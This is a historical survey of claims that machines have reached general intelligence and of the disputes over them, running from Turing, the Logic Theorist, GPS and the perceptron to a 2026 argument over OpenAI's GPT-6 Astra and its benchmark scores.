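# Claims that machines have become generally intelligent, and the disputes over them, 1956 to 2026

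## What it means to call a machine general

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for a machine with roughly human range and ability across intellectual tasks. Definitions differ, and no body has the authority to choose among them. Since the 1950s, people have periodically announced that such a machine exists, and others have disputed it. The first announcements concerned programs that proved theorems in logic. A recent one concerned GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, replied that he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra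 can't (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*).

Brockman made an arrival claim, a public statement that an existing system is already general, and Walsh made a denial, a public argument that it is not. Both need a standard, the test or condition a system must meet to count as general, and much of the dispute since the 1950s has been about standards more than about machines. Aguilera Briones (2026) observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that people who think AGI has arrived and people who think it is decades away often argue from overlapping evidence.

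### Range and skill

Generality is the range of tasks a single system can handle, including tasks its makers did not prepare it for. Performance is how well it does a given task. A system can be strong in one and weak in the other. Musser illustrates this in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* with a pocket calculator and an early large language model (a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word). The calculator multiplies better than any human but is narrow, meaning it does only one kind of task. The early language model was general but barely articulate. It would attempt a translation, a poem, a quiz question or computer code, and would do most of them badly.

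Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a grading scheme on these two measures in 2023. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which quotes the scheme, performance is "the depth of an AI system's capabilities", and generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches "a target performance threshold". A "Competent" system matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system beats everybody. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that the scheme classifies AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". The language models of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", the lowest general grade.

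Counting the tasks a system can handle requires a threshold for how well it must do them, and a higher threshold shrinks the range. The early language model is very general if clumsy attempts count, but hardly general if the work must be professional. Two people can therefore agree about everything the model did and still disagree about whether it was general. DeepMind's scheme doesn't remove this difficulty. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* points out that the scheme specifies neither which tasks to use nor how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one.

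The clause about unprepared tasks is needed because a system can be trained to do well on particular tasks without being general. François Chollet, the researcher behind a well-known series of reasoning tests, argued in 2019 that test scores measure skill, and that a developer can produce skill with enough training data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the argument. In principle, a product could combine a thousand narrow skills and look general until a user gave it a problem that none of them covered. Sudden failure on a problem slightly outside what a system was built or trained for is called brittleness, and critics of claims that machines have become generally intelligent have looked for it from the beginning.

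Most of the modern evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near the maximum. The score depends on both the model and the harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and may use during a test. ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's tests, places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments with no instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Brockman declared the benchmark saturated, a claim the lower score alone would not support.

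Either of these scores can be defended as Astra's "real" one. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that, awkwardly, a model then seems to gain intelligence from its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A claim that general intelligence has arrived is unclear unless it specifies the harness.

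### Four statements that sound alike

Announcements about general machines tend to run together four statements:

1. This system is general now. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford said so of language models in a 2023 essay, on the ground that the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.
2. This method is enough for generality. Agüera y Arcas believes this as well. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task: predicting the next word well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity.
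3. This system shows first signs of generality. Microsoft researchers wrote in 2023 that GPT-4, an OpenAI model of that year, showed "sparks" of AGI.
4. A general system will exist by a given date. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Astra launch, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman expected an internal system he would call AGI before the end of 2026.

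Different kinds of claims about general intelligence need different evidence. Testers can check a claim that a system is already general by giving the system tasks today. A claim that a method will lead to general intelligence survives the failure of any particular system, since its defender can always reply that a larger one will succeed. A claim that a system shows the first signs of general intelligence is harder to refute than either, because nobody has said how much of a sign is enough. In the "sparks" dispute, as Aguilera Briones describes it, the parties largely agreed on what GPT-4 did and disagreed on whether it counted as such a sign. A forecast can only be checked when its date arrives, and by then few people remember the exact wording.

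Denials divide in the same way. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, writes that no functioning AGI exists and that no reliable evidence shows current computer architectures could produce one. The first claim concerns whether AGI has arrived and the second concerns method, and someone could accept either without the other. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, objects in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole Internet to learn. His objection concerns how language models acquire their abilities and leaves open how many tasks they can do.

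Brockman's remarks show how quickly a speaker can move between the four. "For me personally, I do think we're there" is an arrival claim. But he also said that people looking back in a couple of years would place the creation of AGI at about this time, perhaps with this model, which is a forecast of how others will judge it. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report by *The New Stack* that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said more bluntly that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

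### Turing's substitute question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" He wrote that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, one would have to find it by opinion poll, which he considered absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

Turing describes a game in which a man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator in another sends them typed questions to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing's new question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

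In the imitation game, typed answers keep the interrogator from judging by looks or voice. More important for the later disputes, the interrogator may raise any subject, so the machine's makers cannot prepare it for a known list. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess endgame. In the terms above, the game demands great generality but only ordinary human performance. Turing's imagined player declines to write the sonnet and, after half a minute, gets the sum wrong by a hundred.

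Turing granted that a machine might do something that ought to be called thinking, yet so unlike human thinking that it would play the imitation game badly. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not worry anyone if a machine does play well. Passing the test would therefore be evidence that a machine thinks, but failing it would not be much evidence that it doesn't.

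The same paper contains another sense of "general" that is easy to confuse with the one in dispute. Turing explained that digital computers are universal, meaning that one computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves in discrete steps. General machines in that sense already existed in 1950. But someone has to program the computer afresh for each machine it imitates, so its range depends on its programmers as well. The arguments over AGI concern what a single system can do without a new program for every task.

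One of Turing's two predictions for about the year 2000 was that a computer with a storage capacity of 10⁹ binary digits (about 125 megabytes, some six thousand times the capacity of the Manchester computer, his example) would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would identify it correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. The 70% figure was a forecast of programmers' progress. The game itself sets a stricter standard, because the machine must deceive the interrogator as often as the man does. Many versions of the game have since been staged, including the long-running Loebner Prize, whose results Rehak calls sobering.

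Turing's second prediction was that by the end of the century, educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This is a slightly odd prediction for a paper that opens by refusing to settle the question by how people use words, and it has held up less well than the idea of the game. A quarter of a century after the deadline, people who credit machines with human-like intelligence can still expect to be contradicted.

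### Where the term AGI came from

When John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and others introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a funding proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, they meant machines that could do any task then exclusive to humans, and they did not think they needed the word "general". Over the following decades, most researchers worked on one task at a time, and the term came to cover chess programs and spam filters. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) caught on among researchers who thought their colleagues had lost sight of the original goal.

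Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about a possible arms race. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can replace a human mind in almost any phase of "industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious, but they had to be able to do work such as running a mine or planning a battle. Hardly anyone noticed the phrase at the time. Burnell and colleagues omit the words "industrial or military" when they quote the definition, which makes it seem more philosophical than it was.

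The term was coined a second time, independently, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel says in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he knew this title was too edgy, because "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense". He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, put it in 2001.

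The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing. Goertzel objected that the phrase implied existing systems were weak, which seemed rude to the builders of Deep Blue, and that the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel was not entirely happy with "general" either, since no real system will ever be good at everything. He took generality to be a matter of degree.

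Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time and now teaches at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Scientific American that the new word worked as "a pejorative", dividing the field into people with a serious aim and people supposedly wasting their time. She points out that some of the "narrow" work later helped to advance machine intelligence.

Gubrud's definition starts from human-level performance, which the book's definition does not mention. The book instead requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when its makers created it. A broad but mediocre system that could learn and had some understanding of itself might meet the book's definition but would certainly not meet Gubrud's. Musser is describing this kind of gap when he writes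 that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions and has not arrived by others.

### The main claims and denials, 1956 to 2026

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Rehak recalls that the milestone for general AI was once beating the world chess champion, and that it became writing text after a machine had done that. "Moving the goalposts" is the related accusation that someone has changed a standard after the fact.

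Some rows below do not record arrival claims in the strict sense. The rows for expert systems (programs built from specialists' rules), Cyc and Gato concern a method, and those for the perceptron and GPT-4 concern first signs. Taube and Lighthill were attacking a whole field, so their rows have no claimant.

| Date | System | Claimant | Objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Logic Theorist | Herbert Simon, Allen Newell | Hubert Dreyfus, 1965 |
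| 1957–59 | General Problem Solver | Newell, J. C. Shaw, Simon | Dreyfus, 1965 and 1972; Drew McDermott, 1976 |
| 1958 | Perceptron | Frank Rosenblatt, US Navy | Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, 1969 |
| 1961 | "Thinking machines" at large | – | Mortimer Taube |
| 1973 | AI research at large | – | James Lighthill |
| Late 1970s on | Expert systems | Edward Feigenbaum | Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, 1986 |
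| 1984 on | Cyc | Douglas Lenat | Brian Cantwell Smith, 1991 |
| 2022 | Gato | Nando de Freitas, DeepMind | Gary Marcus, 2022 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Microsoft researchers | Gary Marcus, 2023 |
| 2023 | Large language models | Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Peter Norvig | Rehak, 2025; Joscha Bach, 2026 |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Greg Brockman, OpenAI; Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Toby Walsh and Rebecca Johnson, 2026 |

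## The first claims: the General Problem Solver and the perceptron

The Logic Theorist, the first program in the table above, only looked for proofs in elementary logic. Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica, wrote it with Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. They had wanted to write a chess program. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that the three looked for something simpler, tried geometry, and ended up with logic partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derive mathematics from logical axioms. Simon carried out the program's steps by hand in December 1955, and the program found its first proof on a computer on 9 August 1956.

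The program mostly worked backwards. To prove B, it looked for an axiom or earlier theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. It used rules of thumb, which Newell and Simon called heuristics, to choose what to try next, but none of them guaranteed a proof.

In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) describe giving the program the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter, in order, and letting it reuse whatever it had proved. It proved 38. About half of those took less than a minute each, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. They then erased the theorems it had proved and had it try a later one, theorem 2.12, again. It had proved this theorem in about ten seconds the first time, but now it failed. When they gave it back one earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes.

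Newell and colleagues counted this in the program's favour, because people also do better with a hint. But some of the credit for the 38 proofs belongs to Whitehead and Russell, who had put the theorems in a helpful order.

They also argued that the program's success came from its heuristics, not the computer's speed. The best exhaustive method they had would have taken hundreds or thousands of years to find proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes. This comparison turned out to be a bit unfair to methods without heuristics. The logician Hao Wang soon wrote a program that used known results about logic to prove more than 200 of the book's theorems in about three minutes of computing, on a somewhat faster machine. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) concedes that Wang's program was much better at the task. He recalls the defence at the time,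 that the aim had been to find out how people solve such problems.

The Logic Theorist surprised its makers once, when it found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that Newell and Simon named the program as co-author of a paper for the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, but the journal rejected it.

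### Simon's 1957 address

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The text was published the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. A note borrows a line from Genesis, about one man's voice and another's hands, to explain why Newell was also named as an author.

Simon's listeners used computers for well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known method. Most executive decisions aren't like that. Simon's example was drafting a sick-leave policy, where the executive is searching for words. He argued that programs like the Logic Theorist had made it possible for computers to work on such problems, because they could make progress without a reliable method. In passages reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist, he concluded that "there are now in the world machines that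 think, that learn ...". He added that the range of problems they could handle would grow until, "in a visible future", it matched the range of the human mind.

Simon said in the address that machines could already think, learn and create, but he only predicted the range of problems they would handle, so his claim about generality was a forecast. He also warned that successful examples were "still very few", and the ones he listed were all narrow. One program told the letter O from the letter A, another played a fair game of checkers, a third designed small electric motors, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music. The field as a whole covered a range of tasks but no single program did, so Simon could not have made the whole claim about existing machines.

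The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in print that it was irresponsible to say machines think, learn and create without carefully stating what the words mean for a machine. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor---Reply*, took his charges to be that their predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and answered each in turn. They said they had used the words to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans" (quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein). That reply kept them from arguing that a machine "thinks" only in some special sense, an option many later claimants have kept available.

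Simon also made four predictions for the following ten years:

| Prediction for 1967 | When it came true |
|---|---|
| A computer will be the world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | 1976 or 1996, depending on how much human help one allows |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date; a fair case for the 1990s |
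| Psychologists will express most of their theories as computer programs, or as general descriptions of such programs | Never, as worded |

The theorem is hard to date because people and machines shared the early work. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases, but they worked out the strategy themselves. In 1996 a program by William McCune found a proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, largely on its own. Whether that theorem was "important" is a matter of taste, but AI systems have since proved theorems that clearly are.

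The music prediction is hard to settle because it depends on the opinion of critics, who take no formal vote. The best candidate for fulfilling it is probably a 1997 event at the University of Oregon, where the audience mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for one by Bach. Simon might have claimed success sooner, because a judge he considered competent had already told him that the Illinois computer's music was aesthetically interesting.

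Psychology moved in Simon's direction slowly and only part of the way. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that psychologists accepted the mind as a kind of computer only after they had computers of their own. Even Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which should have been receptive to the idea, had conducted no simulations of thinking as late as 1969. Its computer ran for 83 hours in an average week of 1965–66, and 56 of them went to debugging and maintenance. Talk of information processing spread through the field in the 1970s, but most psychological theories never became programs or statements about programs.

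People usually cite the four predictions as a lesson in over-optimism, and the predicted dates were indeed too optimistic. The predictions are also poor evidence about generality, because separate narrow systems could have fulfilled all four on time.

### How the General Problem Solver worked

Newell, Shaw and Simon knew that the Logic Theorist's methods were specific to logic. They tried to overcome this limit with their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they began in 1957. Newell later called it the first program with "pretensions to generality" (quoted in Laird and Rosenbloom), because it kept its problem-solving machinery separate from the description of any particular problem.

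The design came from watching people. Newell and Simon had subjects think aloud while working on logic problems, and noticed that they tended to choose a step because it would narrow the gap between what they had and what they wanted. GPS needed four kinds of information to do the same:

- *States*, which describe a situation, including the one at the start and the one to reach.
- *Operators*, the actions that turn one state into another, with the conditions under which each is allowed.
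- *Differences* between states, ranked by how serious they are.
- A *table of connections*, which lists the operators that can reduce each difference.

With these in place, GPS ran a procedure called means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the current state with the goal. If they match, stop.
2. Take the most serious difference and look up an operator that reduces it.
3. If the operator's conditions hold, apply it and return to step 1.
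4. If they don't hold, make it a new goal to bring them about, run the whole procedure on that goal, and then apply the operator.

Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate the fourth step, the most important one, with a traveller in Pittsburgh who wants to be in California. The difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, and the operator that reduces it is a flight. But the traveller isn't at the airport and has no ticket, so getting to the airport and buying a ticket become the new problems.

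The Tower of Hanoi puzzle illustrates the procedure. Three disks, small, medium and large, are stacked on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The player must move them all to peg C, one at a time, never placing a disk on a smaller one. The states are arrangements of disks, the operators move a disk from one peg to another, and a difference is a disk on the wrong peg. The larger the misplaced disk, the more serious the difference.

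GPS starts with the large disk, which should be on C. The table of connections gives "move the large disk to C", but the other two disks are on top of it. They have to go to B, so that both the large disk and peg C are clear. This is now the goal, and its most serious difference is the medium disk, which cannot move to B while the small disk sits on it. So the small disk must go to C, out of the way. No obstacle remains, and GPS makes its first move:

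| Move | What it is for |
|---|---|
| 1. Small disk, A to C | Frees the medium disk |
| 2. Medium disk, A to B | Takes the medium disk off the large one |
| 3. Small disk, C to B | Clears peg C for the large disk |
| 4. Large disk, A to C | Removes the most serious difference |
| 5. Small disk, B to A | Frees the medium disk again |
| 6. Medium disk, B to C | Removes the next difference |
| 7. Small disk, A to C | Removes the last difference |

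GPS solves the puzzle in seven moves, the minimum, without a false start. This is less impressive because a person supplied the ranking of differences, which told GPS to deal with the biggest disk first. That rule is most of what a person has to discover to solve the puzzle. If GPS had treated the small disk as the most serious problem, it would have put that disk on its final peg first and then had to take it off again.

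### How general GPS was

The early GPS could handle far fewer kinds of task than its name suggested. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, speaks of an "aspiration" to handle a wide range of tasks, and describes a version that could work on two, symbolic logic and the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. The core of the program took up about 4,700 words of computer memory. The material specific to logic took another 2,100, and the material for the river puzzle took 900. The guide lists roughly twenty items that a programmer might have to consider when adding a third kind of task, including the operators, the ranking of differences, the table of connections and routines for comparing two objects.

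George Ernst worked with Newell to find out how wide a range of problems GPS could handle, which was the subject of Ernst's doctoral thesis. Ernst and Newell's *GPS* (1969) covers eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, the river puzzle, symbolic integration, proofs in a richer logic, parsing sentences, completing series of letters, measuring out water with jugs, and getting a monkey to bananas that hang out of reach. Another task, crossing all seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, is impossible, but GPS could not determine this and could only keep trying routes.

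For each task, someone had to describe the objects, operators, goal and differences in terms the program could use. The University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* says GPS could solve problems in a new area "given domain-specific knowledge about that area". Choosing the description is often the hard part. Laird and Rosenbloom point out that GPS never addressed which features of a situation to include and which to ignore. The programmer had decided that before the program started.

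Ernst and Newell tried to widen the range of tasks GPS could handle while holding its power steady, so they did not measure how much power it lost with each new task. They found that a language rich enough to describe many tasks made it harder for the program to pick out differences and match operators to them, while a language simple enough for that left many tasks out. They also mostly gave GPS small problems that a program written for the task would have handled far better. In another 1969 paper, Newell concluded more generally that the fewer assumptions a method makes about a problem, the less it helps in solving it.

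By then researchers were also less impressed by programs that could each do one difficult thing. Newell's 1983 essay dates a debate over "power versus generality" from about 1965 to 1975. Critics inside the field objected that none of the early programs could manage the ordinary things people call common sense. Researchers turned to toy problems like the monkey and the bananas, which would have looked silly ten years earlier.

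The best case for GPS is that the same problem-solving code worked on eleven quite different tasks, while earlier programs had each handled only one. Its means-ends analysis also became a standard part of AI planning systems. But GPS had almost no generality if the term includes tasks that a system's makers did not prepare it for. Its makers said most of this themselves.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

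Newell and Simon put their position most carefully in their lecture on receiving the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, in October 1975. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the version published in March 1976, states it in one sentence: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

They define a symbol as a physical pattern, such as a mark or an electrical state, that can be part of a larger structure called an expression. A physical symbol system holds a changing collection of expressions, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. An expression *designates* an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can also *interpret* expressions, which means it can carry out the processes they designate.

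They use "necessary" to mean that anything generally intelligent, people included, will turn out on analysis to be a system of this kind. They use "sufficient" to mean that any such system, if large enough, "can be organized further to exhibit general intelligence". General intelligent action, as they define it, has the same scope as human action, so that in any real situation the system can act in ways that suit its own ends and the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

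This is a claim about method, not a claim that a general machine exists, and Newell and Simon call it an empirical hypothesis that "could indeed be false". The necessity half is easier to refute, since a generally intelligent machine that was not a symbol system would disprove it. The sufficiency half is harder to refute because, as with other claims about a method, the failure of any one program doesn't disprove it, so GPS's failures are only weak evidence against it.

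It is also unclear how much the hypothesis rules out. Newell and Simon note that a symbol system strongly resembles any general-purpose computer. If every such computer qualifies, the sufficiency half amounts to little more than the claim that some program would be generally intelligent. They insist they mean something more specific, that the intelligent machine itself works by manipulating symbols. When a neural network runs on an ordinary computer, the computer manipulates symbols, but the numbers inside the network need not stand for anything in particular, so it isn't obvious whether the network's success would confirm or refute the hypothesis.

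### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The symbolic approach had a rival almost from the start. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, wanted a machine that began with hardly any instructions and learned from examples. He called his design the perceptron and thought of it as a simplified model of a brain.

The US Navy, which helped pay for the work, demonstrated the perceptron to reporters in Washington in July 1958. No perceptron machine existed yet, so a large IBM computer belonging to the Weather Bureau simulated one. After fifty attempts, the simulation had learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The New York Times* reported the next day that the Navy expected the eventual machine to "be able to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious" of its existence. According to the same report, Rosenblatt said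 it would be the first device to think as the human brain does, and the Navy planned to build one within about a year for $100,000.

It is hard to apportion blame for the wide gap between the demonstration with cards and the prediction of consciousness. The boldest sentence is a reporter's account of what the Navy expected. A few years later, in his book *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But he had conducted the demonstration himself, and the remark about thinking like a brain is attributed to him.

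The learning rule is simple enough to work by hand. A perceptron receives inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, each 1 or 0, and gives each a weight, w₁, w₂ and so on. It answers "yes" if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b > 0

and "no" otherwise, where b is one more adjustable number. When the answer is right, nothing changes. When it says "no" and should have said "yes", the rule adds each input to its weight and adds 1 to b. When it says "yes" and should have said "no", the rule subtracts them instead.

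Suppose x₁ is 1 for a card marked on the left, x₂ is 1 for a card marked on the right, and the machine should output "yes" only for cards marked on the right. w₁, w₂ and b start at zero, so it outputs "no" for every card. This is wrong for a right-hand card, so w₂ and b rise to 1. A left-hand card then gets a "yes", because b alone is above zero, so w₁ falls to −1 and b returns to 0. From then on the machine classifies both cards correctly, though nobody has given it a definition of left or right.

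Rosenblatt and others proved that if any setting of the weights gets every example right, this rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. That theorem is the most substantial part of the perceptron claim. The same rule can be applied to letters, faces or radar blips, with a person supplying labelled examples instead of the operators and table of connections that GPS needed. In that respect the perceptron came closer than GPS to handling tasks that its makers had not prepared it for. But for some tasks no setting of the weights gets every example right, and the theorem does not apply to them.

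### What Minsky and Papert proved

The smallest case in which no setting works has two inputs, and the machine should output "yes" only when exactly one of them is 1. It must output "no" when both inputs are 0, so b ≤ 0. It must output "yes" when only one input is 1, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. It must output "no" when both are 1, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so training cannot find a setting that works.

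Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT went much further in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Rosenblatt's design had a layer of fixed detectors between the picture and the adjustable weights. With enough detectors, each connected to the whole picture, a perceptron can in principle compute anything, so Minsky and Papert studied what happens when each detector is connected to only some of the dots. They proved that to tell whether the number of black dots is odd, at least one detector must be connected to every dot. They also proved that no fixed limit on the dots per detector is enough to tell, for pictures of every size, whether a figure is all in one piece. These were serious results for a method that supposedly needed only examples. A child can usually tell at a glance whether a figure is in one piece, if it isn't too convoluted.

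Minsky and Papert did not prove that networks with more layers of adjustable weights have the same limits, and such networks don't. For the two-input problem, one unit can detect "at least one" and another "both", and a third can output "yes" when the first fires and the second doesn't. Researchers lacked a good way to train the units in the middle, because the examples give the right answer only for the last one. Minsky and Papert wrote that in their "intuitive judgment" the extension to more layers was sterile, and they called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. The judgment was wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how much each middle weight contributed to an error, and today's language models descend from such networks.

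The book surely discouraged some funders and students of neural network research, and people often say that it killed the field for more than a decade, but the two camps had parted before it came out. Newell, who admits that he was a partisan, dates the separation to between 1955 and 1965. The symbolic camp worked on games, proofs and puzzles and found pattern recognition rather trivial. The neural network camp regarded recognition as the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving as something added on top.

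### Minsky's prediction in *Life*

In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could plan a route through a few rooms and push boxes around. Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, was derived directly from GPS. Darrach called Shakey the first electronic person and quoted Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "three to eight years". According to the quotation, the machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Within months it would teach itself to the level of a genius, and soon after that its powers would be incalculable.

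Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him, and his 1967 textbook, *Computation*, gives him some support. In it he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", which is optimistic, but a generation is much longer than eight years. Still, someone that optimistic might well have said something stronger in conversation with a journalist. If the quotation is accurate, its longest deadline passed in 1978, when no machine could do all five things on the list.

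## The first denials: Taube, Dreyfus, Lighthill and McDermott

Critics answered the early claims within a few years. Most of them argued both that the evidence for a general machine was thin, which a better program could fix, and that there were things no digital computer could ever do, however it was programmed. Their complaints about the evidence have held up much better than their claims about limits.

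### Taube on the name of GPS

Mortimer Taube, a library scientist with a doctorate in philosophy, developed an indexing method that was a forerunner of modern search systems. In 1961 he published *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines*, which criticized the General Problem Solver (GPS), among other targets. He objected that the program's makers had called it a general solver of problems when they had shown only that it worked on a few tidy puzzles. In *New Article on History of AI Criticism*, Garvey (2021) announces "The 'General Problem Solver' Does Not Exist", a study of Taube's book.

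Taube thought the name was a symptom of a larger problem. Bardi (2024) explains in *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI* that Taube compared AI's ambitions with astrology's search for respectability and with the early promises of translation machines. He complained that scientists had begun to accept explanations merely because nothing ruled them out, at which point "science becomes indistinguishable from superstition".

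Taube was right about the name. GPS eventually worked on eleven kinds of task, but someone had to prepare each of them for it.

Bardi also credits Taube with the charge that the field's theories were largely untestable, which is less fair. In 1961 Newell and Simon published a comparison between the steps GPS took on a logic problem and the remarks of a person solving the same problem aloud. The two did not always match. At one point the person realised that he should have applied a rule only to the left-hand side of an expression, and went back to correct this. Newell and Simon admitted that nothing in GPS corresponded to this correction. They could identify where their theory failed, so it was testable.

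An objection like Taube's also fails once someone produces the missing evidence. It justified doubting GPS in 1961, but not calling thinking machines a myth.

### Dreyfus on early success

Hubert Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT in the early 1960s when, as Brey (2001) recounts, his students told him that the computer had made his theories of knowledge obsolete. He looked at the programs, and RAND, where Newell and Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, published his findings as *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus 1965). He surveyed four areas of research and found that each had made a good, or at least hopeful, start and then slowed down.

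| Area | What had worked | What had not, by 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion | Chess programs played badly; in 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the one by Newell, Shaw and Simon in 35 moves |
| Problem solving | The Logic Theorist's 38 proofs; GPS's puzzles | Newell wrote in 1962 that most of the problems in organising such programs were still unsolved to some extent |
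| Translation | A mechanical dictionary, in 1954 | After about $16 million of US government money, no program could reliably choose the right word from context |
| Pattern recognition | Programs read Morse code and hand-printed letters | Programmers usually had to choose the features; no machine could read ordinary print of all kinds |

Dreyfus took his explanation partly from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a disillusioned machine translation researcher. He argued that early researchers had solved many problems quickly and assumed that only a few remained, but had solved only the easy ones. He added that if any movement towards a goal counts as progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

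This warning was sound, and there was already an example from the field. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but by 1963 they were not doing so.

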